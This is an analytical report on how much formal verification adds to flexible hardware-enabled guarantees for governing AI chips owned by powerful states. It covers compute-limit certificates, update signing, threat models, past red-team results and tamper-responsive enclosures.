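# How much formal verification adds to AI chip governance when the chip owner is a powerful state

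## AI chips that check their own use, and a state that owns them

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built for the large matrix calculations that train and run AI models. Training a leading model takes thousands of them working together, and a few companies design and make them. Researchers in AI governance therefore think governments could use the chips to check what an AI developer is doing. One proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would place a small auditable "guarantee processor" next to the chip. It would observe the chip's work, compare it with a set of rules and sign statements about the result. A secure enclosure would protect the chip and the guarantee processor from tampering.

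Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to establish that a design or program meets a written specification. Such a proof for the guarantee processor would rule out a class of software flaws. Its value is harder to judge when a powerful state owns the chips, because the state can also attack the casing or the factory, which the proof doesn't cover.

The idea came from the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad). The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set out an early version with a strict requirement that even highly sophisticated physical tampering could not defeat the mechanism without permanently disabling the device. ARIA, a British research funding agency, then commissioned a fuller treatment. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) start from the problem that major states are unlikely to restrain their AI programmes without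 credible assurance that their rivals are doing the same. No inspector exists whom all of these states would trust to look inside their programmes. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that the design's most distinctive advantages are in international governance, so it is meant for cases where a state owns the chips. Cryptography alone could in theory prove some of the same claims without new hardware, but IFP, an American think tank, considers that those methods still require far too much computation for AI workloads.

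### What the hardware does

In the strongest version of the design, all data and instructions sent to the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor or a buffer it can read. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls this arrangement an interlock. The processor can then record which other chips the accelerator exchanges data with, and it may be able to read the accelerator's memory. Power draw and the accelerator's performance counters provide further evidence, and an owner who wants to disguise a workload has to keep all this evidence consistent. The interlock also treats the accelerator as a black box, which is useful when the parties to a treaty do not trust the accelerator's maker.

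The checking is fairly ordinary computation. In one scheme, the developer declares the operations that make up a workload, mostly matrix multiplications and transfers between chips, and the guarantee processor repeats a random sample of them and compares the answers. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to match the speed of just one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, and think a slower one could be enough. If the workload passes, the processor signs a certificate with a private key stored inside the device. The owner can show the certificate to a treaty partner without revealing the model, data or code. Devices can also combine their results into a single high-level claim, for example that training a model took less than a stated amount of compute.

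Anyone who extracted the private key could sign false certificates, and anyone who tampered with the link between processor and accelerator could supply a harmless-looking record of a forbidden workload. The enclosure is meant to prevent both attacks. In Petrie and colleagues' version, sensors detect an attempt to break in and the device wipes its secrets, including the signing key. The same trigger can also destroy the AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses on it. The enclosure could surround a single chip, a server tray or a whole rack.

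Rules for AI will need to change, but anyone able to change them could also remove them. The guarantee processor would therefore accept new software only with valid signatures from at least *k* of *n* named parties. Those parties could be the chip's owner alone or a group of states, and a small change to a parameter could need fewer signatures than a new set of rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a device might have to install an update about every three months, or the guarantee processor would block the AI chip. States that fear a hostile majority could agree on a minimum level of use that no update can revoke. Petrie and Aarne point out that nobody could then repair a security flaw in the irrevocable part without the cooperation of the chip's users.

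### A compute limit, from workload to signed claim

Suppose a treaty forbids training any model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps used to measure compute). Ordinary bookkeeping would not show whether a developer complied, because the developer could report that 80% of a data centre runs finished models and 20% trains new ones while using all of it for one large training run. Petrie and Aarne sketch a way to count compute by following the data instead.

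Each accelerator begins with a power cycle that clears its memory. Its guarantee processor opens a session with a new identifier and a counter at zero, and adds to the counter as the accelerator works. Whenever data leaves for another accelerator, the processor attaches its whole log, which lists every session that could have influenced the data and the FLOP count of each. The receiving processor merges this list with its own. Where both contain the same session, it keeps the higher number. If $c_s$ is the count for session $s$, the total behind a piece of data is

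$$C = \sum_s c_s.$$

Each log records every accelerator's work separately because a single running total, though simpler, would count some work twice when data returns to an accelerator that has already processed it. For example, accelerator A might do 2,000 FLOP and send the result to B, which does another 1,000 and sends it back. With running totals, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000 FLOP for work that took 3,000. With separate entries, A's log holds 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A list of a million sources takes up roughly 30 megabytes, which is manageable.

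A developer could also get around the limit by training up to it, exporting the half-trained model and bringing it back as "training data" for a new run whose compute count starts from zero. So the guarantee processor logs a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all data entering the cluster. Either an auditor vouches for the data behind the hash, or the developer has to wait before using it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that with a three-month wait, a developer would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach $10^{27}$ FLOP in stages. The finished model leaves the cluster with a signed certificate of the log, and the hardware can reduce that log to only the claim that the total is below $10^{26}$ FLOP.

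Petrie and Aarne found gaps in their own scheme. If a processor sends its log ahead of a long stream of data, the accelerator can keep computing after the count has gone out and use that extra work to shape the end of the stream. They propose declaring a margin in advance and halting the stream if the extra work exceeds it. The count may also miss work on messages that are never sent, such as failed attempts at synthetic training examples.

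Formal verification would deal with only one of these gaps. Engineers first write a specification, a precise statement of what the device must do, such as never issuing a certificate whose total is below the work that influenced the data. They then construct a proof that the code or circuit meets the specification in every possible state, including ones no tester thought of, and a computer program checks each step. The proof rests on assumptions, for instance that the hardware executes instructions correctly and that nobody has stolen the key. An attempt to prove the certificate rule would fail at the streaming gap and so expose it. It would not expose the discarded work, because the specification doesn't cover it. Davidad, in *flexHEG*, a recorded talk, cites HACMS, a project that the American defence research agency DARPA ran in the 2010s, as a demonstration that engineers can build systems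 with no exploitable bugs "in the software domain". That limit matters a lot when the owner has a hardware laboratory and could attack the chip physically.

### Past conduct and future conduct

States could want two different things from this hardware. One is a trustworthy record of past use, such as whether the chips stayed under a limit last year. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure, where tampering leaves traces an inspector can find, sufficient for this purpose. It only has to ensure that nobody can tamper with many devices unnoticed. Such an enclosure probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, and its designers could borrow seals and cameras from the monitoring of nuclear material. Software updates can also be voluntary, because each certificate identifies the rules it covers.

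The other is a commitment about the future, which has to hold even if the government that made it changes its mind. Signs of tampering on a casing won't stop an owner who no longer cares what inspectors find. Enforcement therefore needs a tamper-responsive enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can bypass the guarantee logic. It also needs mandatory updates, because otherwise the owner could keep the old rules indefinitely.

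This difference comes from the kind of opponent each is designed to withstand. A covert adversary breaks the rules only if it expects to escape detection, while an overt adversary is willing to break them openly. For treaty verification, which checks that a state does what it has agreed to do, Petrie and Aarne treat states as covert adversaries, arguing that open violation would make the checking pointless. Enforcement has to withstand both kinds. The distinction is less clear in practice than in a threat model, because a government could comply with a treaty for years while secretly developing an attack, then use it on all its chips the day it withdraws.

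### What a state can bring

Petrie and Aarne use the Volkswagen emissions fraud, which involved dozens of employees, as a guide to how large a secret project a company can run. They allow for hundreds of specialists if a state works covertly, because secret technical projects are central to the work of national security services. A state in open breach might deploy thousands. These figures are judgements about scale, not measurements, but it would be odd to plan for much less.

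How much such a workforce can achieve depends partly on how much work each chip requires. A state needs to find a flaw and work out a method only once, but it must carry out the attack on every chip it targets. With a software flaw, this may take almost no effort per chip, whereas physical modification takes equipment and skilled time for each device, and some attempts will fail. The number of chips a state must attack also depends on its purpose. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, might require one compromised device, while escaping a licensing rule might require thousands or millions.

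Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, divides adversaries into three tiers. Tier 1 is commercial actors who want to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties. They mostly attack software and rules, and Ansari thinks existing techniques such as signed firmware can in principle deal with them. Tier 2 is well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions, who could realistically carry out selective physical attacks with commercially available tools. Tier 3 is nation-states, which have failure-analysis laboratories like those chipmakers use to take faulty chips apart, and can alter circuits or reverse-engineer a whole design.

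Ansari nevertheless thinks it economically implausible that even a state would tamper with thousands of chips one by one, though he gives no cost estimate. He sees a greater danger in supply-chain compromise, which can put one backdoor in an entire production run. Petrie and Aarne are more cautious. They think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they find the cost per device hard to estimate. Ansari also concludes that hardware facing a state needs to reveal tampering but doesn't need to prevent it perfectly. That is sound when the state wants to hide its tampering, but it offers little protection if the state is willing to tamper openly.

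A state can influence suppliers without breaking into anything. No government would accept guarantee hardware that might contain a rival's backdoor, so the parties to a treaty may all demand a role in designing and making it. Petrie and Aarne warn that this gives each party a chance to plant subtle weaknesses, particularly in complex components that are hard to verify formally, such as the enclosure.

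Their threat analysis lists six attack routes. In the table below, the right-hand column follows from the design as they describe it.

| Attack route | Protection that answers it |
|---|---|
| Flaws in the firmware, the low-level software on the device | Formal verification |
| Badly specified rules, under which a forbidden workload passes as compliant | Outside review of the specification, then rule updates; a proof takes the specification as given |
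| Physical tampering with the parts that enforce limits | Secure enclosure, with inspection behind it |
| Backdoors from design or manufacture | Control of manufacture and distribution |
| Secret changes to a cluster, such as a hidden link between two supposedly separate ones | Inspection, with encrypted links between guarantee processors |
| Attacks on the systems that authorise devices, such as theft of signing keys | Secure key storage and division of signing power among several parties |

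Formal verification is the main defense against one of the six routes of attack, but counting routes is a poor way to measure its value, because exploiting a firmware flaw may be the easiest attack to repeat. A state that found such a flaw could perhaps use it on every accelerator it owns.

### How far the hardware has come

The 2024 memo anticipated compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne mentioned one existing prototype, which takes high-resolution measurements of a chip's power use. A guarantee processor would need those measurements as one of its inputs, but the prototype is far less than a sealed processor on the accelerator's data path. They outlined a $10 million to $100 million programme to build a working system, and thought it could be deployed within two to four years if integration with existing hardware proved straightforward. A recruitment notice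 by Jonathan H says TamperSec develops secure enclosures for AI hardware, but this is the company's own account, not a test result.

In April 2026 Ansari still placed flexHEG in the category "requires R&D", which covers mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari takes the more conservative view where sources disagree, and the rating is compatible with the existence of a power-measurement device. But the rating means that arguments about the complete system, including those about the value of a proof, are about a design that has no track record against attacks.

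Coverage, the share of a state's relevant AI chips that carry working guarantee hardware, would also take time to grow. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that the full mechanism would mainly go into new chips, while older ones would run for years with limited guarantees or none. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work.

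Some researchers would rather not depend on the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes observing the link between a data centre and the outside world, and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes network taps that don't require chips both sides trust. The tap design still needs a few minimal, security-critical devices to hash and compare the recorded traffic. A proof about those devices, rather than about a processor inside the chip's casing, could still be useful.

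## What a proof about the guarantee processor rules out and what it assumes

A proof about the guarantee processor could cover up to four layers, from top to bottom: the code that checks a workload against the rules, the firmware that runs this code, the design of the processor that executes the firmware, and the network of logic gates that software tools generate from the design. A proof at one layer assumes that the layer below works as described. Proving the lower layer removes that assumption, but the last assumptions concern a physical chip, and no proof can show that a particular chip in a state's data centre matches its design.

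### From the rules to the gates

In the compute-limit scheme, a proof about the rule-checking code could show that it never signs a certificate when the logged total exceeds the limit, and that a malformed log can't crash it or corrupt its memory. The proof would assume that the incoming figures are true, because even correct code would get a wrong total from false ones. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner may be able to falsify what a guarantee processor reads from the accelerator's memory if the data passes through other components on the way.

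Some rules are much easier to state precisely than others. The number of linked accelerators and the FLOP behind an output can be calculated by adding up entries in a log. Petrie and Aarne would eventually like the hardware to detect whether a developer is using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), or whether it ran safety evaluations properly. Someone would have to define reinforcement learning in terms of matrix multiplications and data transfers. The proof would show only that the code applies that definition faithfully, so a developer could still look for a training method that falls just outside it.

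The firmware starts the device, guards its keys, keeps programs apart and decides which updates to accept. Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for the update decision, which shows what engineers might prove. Let $A$ be the set of authorised signers, $p_i$ the public key of signer $i$, $\sigma_i$ that signer's signature and $h(f)$ the hash of the new firmware $f$. If $V$ equals 1 for a valid signature, the device may accept $f$ only when

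$$\left|\{\, i \in A : V(p_i, h(f), \sigma_i) = 1 \,\}\right| \ge k.$$

A proof of this property would rule out code that counts one signer twice. It would still assume that nobody can forge a signature, that the parties guard their private keys, and that each name on the list belongs to a different party. The formula also leaves out the age of the firmware, so an old version that *k* parties once signed still satisfies it, even if they have since found a flaw in that version. Petrie and Aarne ask for separate protection against a return to old versions, but a proof would cover this only if engineers included it in the specification.

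*Towards a Formally Verified Security Monitor for VM-based Confidential Computing* (Ozga, Hunt and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a firmware proof can assume about hardware. The IBM researchers are working on a proof for a security monitor, a small program that isolates confidential workloads from the rest of a machine. They assume eight hardware properties as axioms, including that a reset always starts the protected boot code and that the processor can erase every internal trace of earlier work. They exclude physical attacks on the processor, memory and connections, along with most deliberately induced faults, and they trust the proof checker and the tool that produces the final machine code. An attacker who has physical possession of the device can make some of these axioms false. For example, physically disturbing the processor can make a correct signature check give the wrong answer.

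A proof about the processor's design could show that the circuit executes each instruction as the firmware proof assumes, which would turn several of these axioms into proved results. Chip designers already use formal verification on small blocks, though they usually rely on randomised simulation for a whole design. A guarantee processor is easier to verify this way than an AI chip because it can be smaller, simpler and slower. With the interlock, nobody has to prove anything about the accelerator itself. But Petrie and Aarne would like the version on the network path to encrypt 800 or even 1,600 gigabits per second, or to control separate hardware that does. Either option would make the circuit larger or add another component to trust.

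Engineers can then prove that the network of gates is logically equivalent to the design, which rules out errors in the translation. This proof treats gates as ideal switches. It doesn't cover secrets that leak through timing or power use unless someone models those effects, and it assumes the factory built the circuit as specified.

### What this does to the six attack routes

Proofs at all four layers would largely rule out attacks through the firmware. They would do nothing about badly specified rules or hidden links between clusters. A proof about the original circuit also doesn't apply to a physically altered one. A proof can't prevent the theft of signing keys, but it can guarantee that a thief with fewer than *k* keys cannot install an update.

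The proof could help more with backdoors than its usual description suggests. If the specification covers everything the processor may do, a secret command in the design that bypasses the rules would make the proof fail. Each state could run the proof checker on its own computers, so it would not have to trust the engineers who wrote the design or the proof. A report from security testers is less useful between rivals, because each state has to trust the testers' skill and honesty. The proof covers only the design, so a factory could still make a processor that differs from it.

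### Red teams against proved software

The best-documented evidence that proofs stop software attacks comes from HACMS, the DARPA project that Davidad cites. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a hobbyist quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. A red team of professional penetration testers attacked each vehicle before the work began and again after each of three 18-month phases. The testers had the source code and design documents, and they typically had six weeks.

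Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that when the aircraft ran their original software, the red team compromised the helicopter within an hour and broke into the quadcopter in several simple ways, partly because its radio link had no encryption. After the first phase, the quadcopter ran about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. The researchers had proved that this code was memory-safe, meaning that no input could make it read or overwrite memory it shouldn't touch, and that it discarded malformed or unauthenticated messages. The red team could not break in over the radio.

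In a much harder test in the second phase, the researchers installed seL4, a formally verified microkernel (the small core of an operating system), on the communications computer. seL4 divided the machine into two compartments, one for critical code and one for Linux and the camera software. The red team had full administrator control of the Linux compartment. It destroyed the camera software during a flight but could not leave the compartment or disturb the flight controls. In the third phase, the helicopter also withstood malware from a simulated disloyal maintenance worker and from a camera module infected before delivery.

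The red team's final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the formally verified components it assessed. It called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack", which is a weaker claim than that nobody could hack them. Gernot Heiser (2021) of the seL4 team later announced that attendees at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, had failed to defeat the quadcopter that August. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that attackers did hijack a conventional version through its camera. DARPA (2025) says that nobody has hacked the verified system. However, DARPA paid for the work, and few attackers have had much reason to spend years on a research aircraft.

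In HACMS, Fisher and colleagues assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access. They concentrated on remote attacks because these are easier to scale. Ruling out physical access is reasonable when the attacker is targeting another country's helicopters, but a state that owns its AI chips has unlimited physical access to them. HACMS is therefore evidence only about attacks through firmware.

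Even there, the results don't isolate the effect of the proofs. The teams also added authentication, redesigned the architecture and rewrote much of the code in Ivory, a memory-safe language. Nobody gave the red team an aircraft with all of these improvements and no proofs. The Linux test comes closest, because the attackers were already inside the computer and seL4 was the main barrier left, but it didn't include a comparison with a well-tested, unverified microkernel.

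### The IBM 4758

The IBM 4758, a sealed, tamper-responsive card that banks used to protect cryptographic keys, was the nearest early equivalent of a guarantee processor in a secure enclosure. *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith, Perez and colleagues, 1999) describes how it became the first device to earn Level 4, the highest rating under FIPS 140-1, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. An independent laboratory tried a fairly open-ended range of physical attacks, and IBM had to supply a formal model of the internal software and a proof that it was secure within that model.

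IBM's engineers modelled the software that controlled the card's configuration and decided who could load new programs. The model included power failures and tampering responses, because the card had to remain secure if either occurred halfway through an operation. The standard allowed a proof on paper, but the team used an automated theorem prover because it feared people would miss flaws. The proof succeeded, and the engineers found many unnecessary security checks while working on it. They reported that this part of the work alone exceeded two doctoral theses in length and complexity.

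This proof covers a model that Smith and colleagues derived from structured flowcharts of the software, whereas the seL4 proof extends to the machine code. They regarded coding bugs, such as stray memory references, as a largely separate problem and wanted the next version of the standard to require an analysis of these bugs in addition to the proof.

In November 2001 researchers at Cambridge announced that they could extract secret keys from the card, including keys that would reveal customers' PINs. Clayton and Bond (2003) carried out the attack in a simulated banking environment. It took about 20 minutes of uninterrupted access with an insider's permissions, a $995 circuit board and roughly two days of computation. Nobody had to open the enclosure, because the flaws were in the Common Cryptographic Architecture, the banking software that IBM supplied free with the card. IBM had known about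 this type of attack for almost a year, but the researchers saw no sign of a fix in its September 2001 manual.

The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* describes what the device's certificate covered. The hardware and firmware had passed validation at Level 4 and the operating system at Level 3, while the banking software had not been validated. The researchers therefore said they had not broken the validation, but they asked what the validation was worth to a bank if it could leave out the interface the bank used.

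The 4758 shows how a proof about a device's core can give customers too much confidence in the whole product, even though the proof itself did not fail. In flexHEG, the rule-checking code would sit on top of a more stable core, as the banking software did. Perhaps three or four people in a bank held the permissions needed for an attack, but the owner of an AI chip is always an insider and can submit any permitted request in any order. A useful specification would therefore have to cover whole sequences of requests, because requests that are harmless individually may be harmful together.

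### What the proof adds to ordinary good practice

Without a proof, competent developers would still write the firmware in a memory-safe language, test it heavily and hire a red team. The proof adds only the further reduction in risk beyond those measures. Memory-safe languages such as Rust already prevent most of the memory errors that attackers commonly exploit, at far lower cost than a full proof. Ozga and colleagues use Rust partly because its built-in checks reduce how much they have to prove themselves. The baseline may also already include some formal methods. Petrie and Aarne note that the security logic on small control processors inside Nvidia's chips appears to be formally verified.

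The errors that remain after memory safety are mostly errors of logic, such as a compute counter that loses an entry or an update check that accepts too few signatures. A red team may find these, but a processor can enter far more states than anyone can test. A comparison of compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, shows how proof can help. Fisher and colleagues describe Csmith, a tool that tests C compilers with randomly generated programs. By 2011 it had found 325 bugs in various compilers. One of these compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, but its bugs were in an unproved front end and in the model of the hardware. In the proved middle section, about six CPU-years of testing found none of the kinds of errors that appeared in every other compiler.

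Unlike HACMS, this comparison put proved and ordinary software through the same test. The proof made the part it covered more reliable, and the failures were in what it assumed. A compiler differs from a guarantee processor in many ways, and random tests don't show how software would hold up against a determined attacker. But the result makes it hard to argue that careful testing would have worked as well as the proof.

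The difference between testing and proof is larger when the chip owner is powerful. Six weeks of unsuccessful red-teaming is reassuring against an attacker who might also spend six weeks, but much less so against a state with hundreds of specialists and several years, which can search places the testers never reached. A proof doesn't weaken as the attacker searches longer, provided its assumptions hold, but the attacker can put that effort into attacking the assumptions instead.

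### The case for provably compliant hardware

Some researchers hope proof can do far more. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed "provably compliant hardware", which would run an AI program only if given a proof that the program meets stated safety rules. They argued that even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible, and that a malicious user could not get around the rules by downloading a model, because the hardware would enforce them wherever the model ran.

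The main objection is that mathematical proofs are about symbols, while harm occurs in the physical world. For example, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. This ruled out certain design errors in the computer, but it could not guarantee a safe landing, or even that one of the computer's transistors would work. Many of the dangers people most want to prevent are also too complex to model. A proof that a DNA sequence is harmless would need a model of its effects on the human body, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

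Supporters reply that the limited use of formal verification so far is a poor guide to the future. They expect stronger attackers to increase the need for strong guarantees, and AI systems that are better at mathematics to make proofs easier to produce. Easier proofs would address doubts about cost and difficulty, but they wouldn't remove the gap between the mathematical model used in a proof and the physical device. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as part of a wider portfolio but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

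The guarantee processor avoids much of the objection about complexity. Checking that total compute stays below $10^{26}$ FLOP requires arithmetic on a log and no model of biology or human behaviour. If a treaty instead required proof that an AI model could not help anyone make a weapon, the objection would apply in full. The objection about the physical world applies strongly in either case, because the chip's owner has the motive and the equipment to make the device differ from the model used in the proof.

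### When the firmware changes

A proof applies to one version of the code. If someone changes a line, the proof may no longer hold, and engineers have to rerun the checker and repair whatever fails. With regular updates, they would have to do this continually. Fisher and colleagues advise developing code and proof together, because proving finished software is harder.

Petrie and Aarne give three months as an example of how long a flexHEG device could run before it needs a new licence. Each licence can specify a minimum firmware version, so the interval limits how long an owner can ignore an update. The code would not necessarily change every three months. Many updates might change only a number, such as the compute limit. Engineers can prove the code correct for every value in an allowed range, so a change within that range would need no new proof.

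New rules need more work, but they don't require changing the whole device. The HACMS teams formally verified the parts that security depended on and used seL4 to contain the rest. A guarantee processor could likewise have a stable, verified core that protects keys, separates programs and checks updates, with the rule-checking code in its own compartment. An error in a new rule could then produce a false certificate, but it could not reveal the signing key or disable the update check. Containment would not make the certificate itself reliable, which is what a treaty partner mainly cares about.

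Lighter tools could check frequent changes. Fisher and colleagues describe Infer, a program that Facebook used to examine each proposed code change in under ten minutes. It establishes only weak properties, such as the absence of certain memory errors, so it could not show that a new rule counts compute correctly. The parties that sign updates could refuse to approve new rule code without a full proof. But if a security flaw needed an urgent repair, they would have to choose between leaving the flaw in place and installing code that nobody had finished proving correct.

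The case for a full proof is strongest for the code that guarantees the irrevocable minimum level of chip use. Engineers would have to prove it correct only once, and relying on testing alone would be risky because the other parties cannot correct the code.

### What a proof costs

Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing the guarantee processor as a reusable circuit block would take 10 to 40 person-years, after 2 to 4 person-years studying existing options. They do not list formal verification among its features, so a proof could add to this figure. Fisher and colleagues compiled data on the effort required for several formally verified systems.

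| System | Size | Person-years | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 lines of code, 480,000 of proof | 13, plus 9 on proof methods and tools | 227 processor cycles for a standard message, against 206 for an unproved rival |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 lines of code and proof | 3 | Programs it compiles run 7% to 12% slower than with the GCC compiler at two common settings |
| CertiKOS hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one machine | 2,000 lines of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 | Less than twice as slow on most tests |
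| FSCQ file system | 24,000 lines of code and proof | Under 5 | 80% of a simple unproved file system |

Of the 13 person-years for seL4, the team spent 2 on design and programming and 11 on the proof. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why seL4 took so much longer than CompCert. A microkernel's correct behaviour takes many pages to specify, whereas a compiler's specification can be short because it only requires the output to mean the same as the input. CompCert also consists of more than ten stages that its author could prove correct one at a time, while the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on each other. A guarantee processor's rules for counting compute and accepting updates are short, but its software for isolating programs resembles seL4. Developers could save much of the effort by adapting a component that already has a proof.

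A proof would be inexpensive for a government. The seL4 proof and its tools took 20 person-years, which would cost $6 million at an assumed $300,000 per person-year. By comparison, Petrie and Aarne suggest $10 million to $100 million for a working flexHEG system. Skilled people and time could be harder to find than money. One study estimated that there were fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts worldwide in 2006. If the proof delayed the hardware by a year, more unprotected chips would be in use.

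These costs come from proofs that specialists largely constructed by hand. AI systems that write proofs could reduce them, and nobody would have to trust those systems, because a sound checker accepts only valid proofs, whoever wrote them. This would help most with frequent updates, which would otherwise require repeated human effort. People would still have to decide whether the formal specification expresses what the treaty's parties agreed. Ozga and colleagues leave that judgement to expert auditors, because a proof checker cannot compare a formula with an intention stated in ordinary language.

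## Secure enclosures and physical attack

Every proof described so far assumes that the physical device works as designed. The secure enclosure has to keep that assumption true even if the owner attacks the device in a laboratory. In Petrie and colleagues' design, the enclosure surrounds the AI chip, all of its memory, and the guarantee processor.

### How an enclosure detects a break-in

A tamper-responsive enclosure measures itself continuously. In one approach, a long, thin conductor winds back and forth through the wall, so that a tool passing through the wall is likely to cut or disturb it. A monitoring circuit measures the conductor's capacitance (its ability to hold electric charge) or the resistance of a conducting mesh. It then compares the reading $m(t)$ with a reference value $m_0$ and raises the alarm when

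$$|m(t) - m_0| > \theta.$$

Readings drift with temperature and age, so a low threshold $\theta$ causes false alarms, while a high one could miss a careful intruder. Even if each enclosure gave a false alarm only once every 1,000 years on average, a state with 100,000 enclosures would have about 100 a year, and each could destroy a working AI chip.

The device can also detect intrusion by measuring how radio waves travel inside the enclosure, because a foreign object or a moved part changes the pattern. Petrie and Aarne caution that the prototype they cite was tested only with metal probes, so its performance against anything else is unknown.

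Some attacks disturb the chip without opening the casing, so further sensors can be added to detect radiation, laser light, irregular supply voltage, and unusual or rapidly changing temperatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading the sensors out and letting each trigger the response independently, because a single alarm circuit would be an obvious target.

The sensors also need power when the chip is unplugged, for example during shipping, so the design includes a battery. Designers have to decide what happens when the battery runs down. If the device treats lost power as tampering, an owner could lose chips that sat in a warehouse too long. If it doesn't, the chip is unmonitored until power returns.

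### From the alarm to erasure or destruction

Once an alarm has made the device erase its signing key, an intruder can't use the key to issue false certificates. Other parties also need to know that tampering has happened, because the owner might otherwise put the accelerator back into service. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate any device that misses one. Cutting the connection wouldn't help an intruder, because the missed signal would also prompt an investigation.

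The accelerator still works without the key, so for enforcement the device also has to destroy it. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

- Large capacitors charge during normal operation and release a damaging voltage into critical parts of the chip. This needs no change to the main chip, which makes it suitable for existing accelerators.
- Antifuses are tiny connections that start open and close permanently under high voltage. The chip would contain thousands or millions of them and work only if they were in the right pattern. This method is highly effective, but the chip's maker has to design it in from the start.
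- Nanothermite, a material that reacts very quickly and produces intense heat, could sit on the chip's surface. This is the most experimental option.

Whichever method designers choose, it has to finish before the intruder can disable the guarantee logic. It also creates a new risk for the owner, because a rival that found a way to trigger it remotely could destroy a country's AI chips. Engineers could use formal verification to prove that an alarm always leads to erasure, even if the power fails halfway through, and that no outside message can trigger destruction. IBM's model of the 4758 already covered tampering responses in a similar way. But such a proof starts from the sensor's signal, so it can't show that the sensor will detect a real intruder.

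### Enclosures that generate their own key

A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a secret key from random manufacturing differences in a physical object, usually a memory circuit on the chip. An enclosure could work the same way, with the key derived from the electrical properties of a mesh inside its wall. Cutting through the wall would change those properties, so the device would derive the wrong key and could no longer sign certificates or decrypt its own data.

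This design combines features of tamper-evident and tamper-responsive enclosures. It needs no battery, because damage to the enclosure destroys the key even if the device is switched off. An attacker also can't find the key by scanning an inactive device, because the key isn't stored.

However, generating the key may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. A PUF enclosure would therefore still need active sensors while the chip is running.

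The key is also exposed while the device uses it, because it passes through ordinary wires and storage circuits. A "strong PUF" can generate many different keys, so the device doesn't have to read the same secret repeatedly, but it still needs the same key each time it decrypts the same data. Designers could instead place the vulnerable circuits where nobody can reach them without first destroying the PUF, but this works only if the physical layout protects the circuits as well as the designers think it does.

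A physical unclonable function (PUF) is weakest as a means of enforcement. Tampering destroys the PUF's key, but this stops a state from using the accelerator only if the key protects something the accelerator can't run without, such as its firmware or the settings that tune each chip. But a state would need to obtain that firmware only once to unlock all its devices, and Petrie and Aarne point out that a single rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it.

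### Heat, cables and repairs

Companies have sold sealed cryptographic processors for decades, but an AI chip is much harder to seal. Nvidia's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that adapting existing enclosures may take substantial work, partly because the heat has to escape without weakening the security boundary.

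The protective layer can go between the chip and its cooling pad, but it must then be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. Otherwise the enclosure must also contain the cooling pad and needs another way to let heat out. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest openings filled with metal-coated foam, which lets air through but blocks any straight line of sight. Radio sensors could check that the foam's shape hasn't changed. For liquid cooling, pipes could pass through the wall, or the liquid could circulate entirely inside and transfer its heat out through an exchanger in the wall. The closed loop avoids openings for coolant, but if its pump fails, someone has to open the enclosure.

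Data has to cross the boundary as well. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) identifies fast connections between chips, along with cooling, as an obstacle to tamper-proof enclosures that remain affordable at scale. Any unencrypted link outside the enclosure is a place where an attacker could read or change data. Petrie and Aarne make a rough estimate of what encryption would cost on Nvidia's H100, which can perform about $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ simple operations per second. If encrypting and authenticating one byte takes 75 operations, then traffic of $b$ bytes per second uses this share of the chip's capacity:

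$$\frac{75\,b}{1.98 \times 10^{15}}.$$

The share is about 0.5% for the link towards the wider network (128 gigabytes per second), 3% for the fast links to nearby accelerators (900 gigabytes per second) and 11% for the chip's own memory (3,000 gigabytes per second). Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce these shares. Because the memory's share is the largest, it still helps to keep the memory inside the enclosure, where its traffic doesn't need the same protection.

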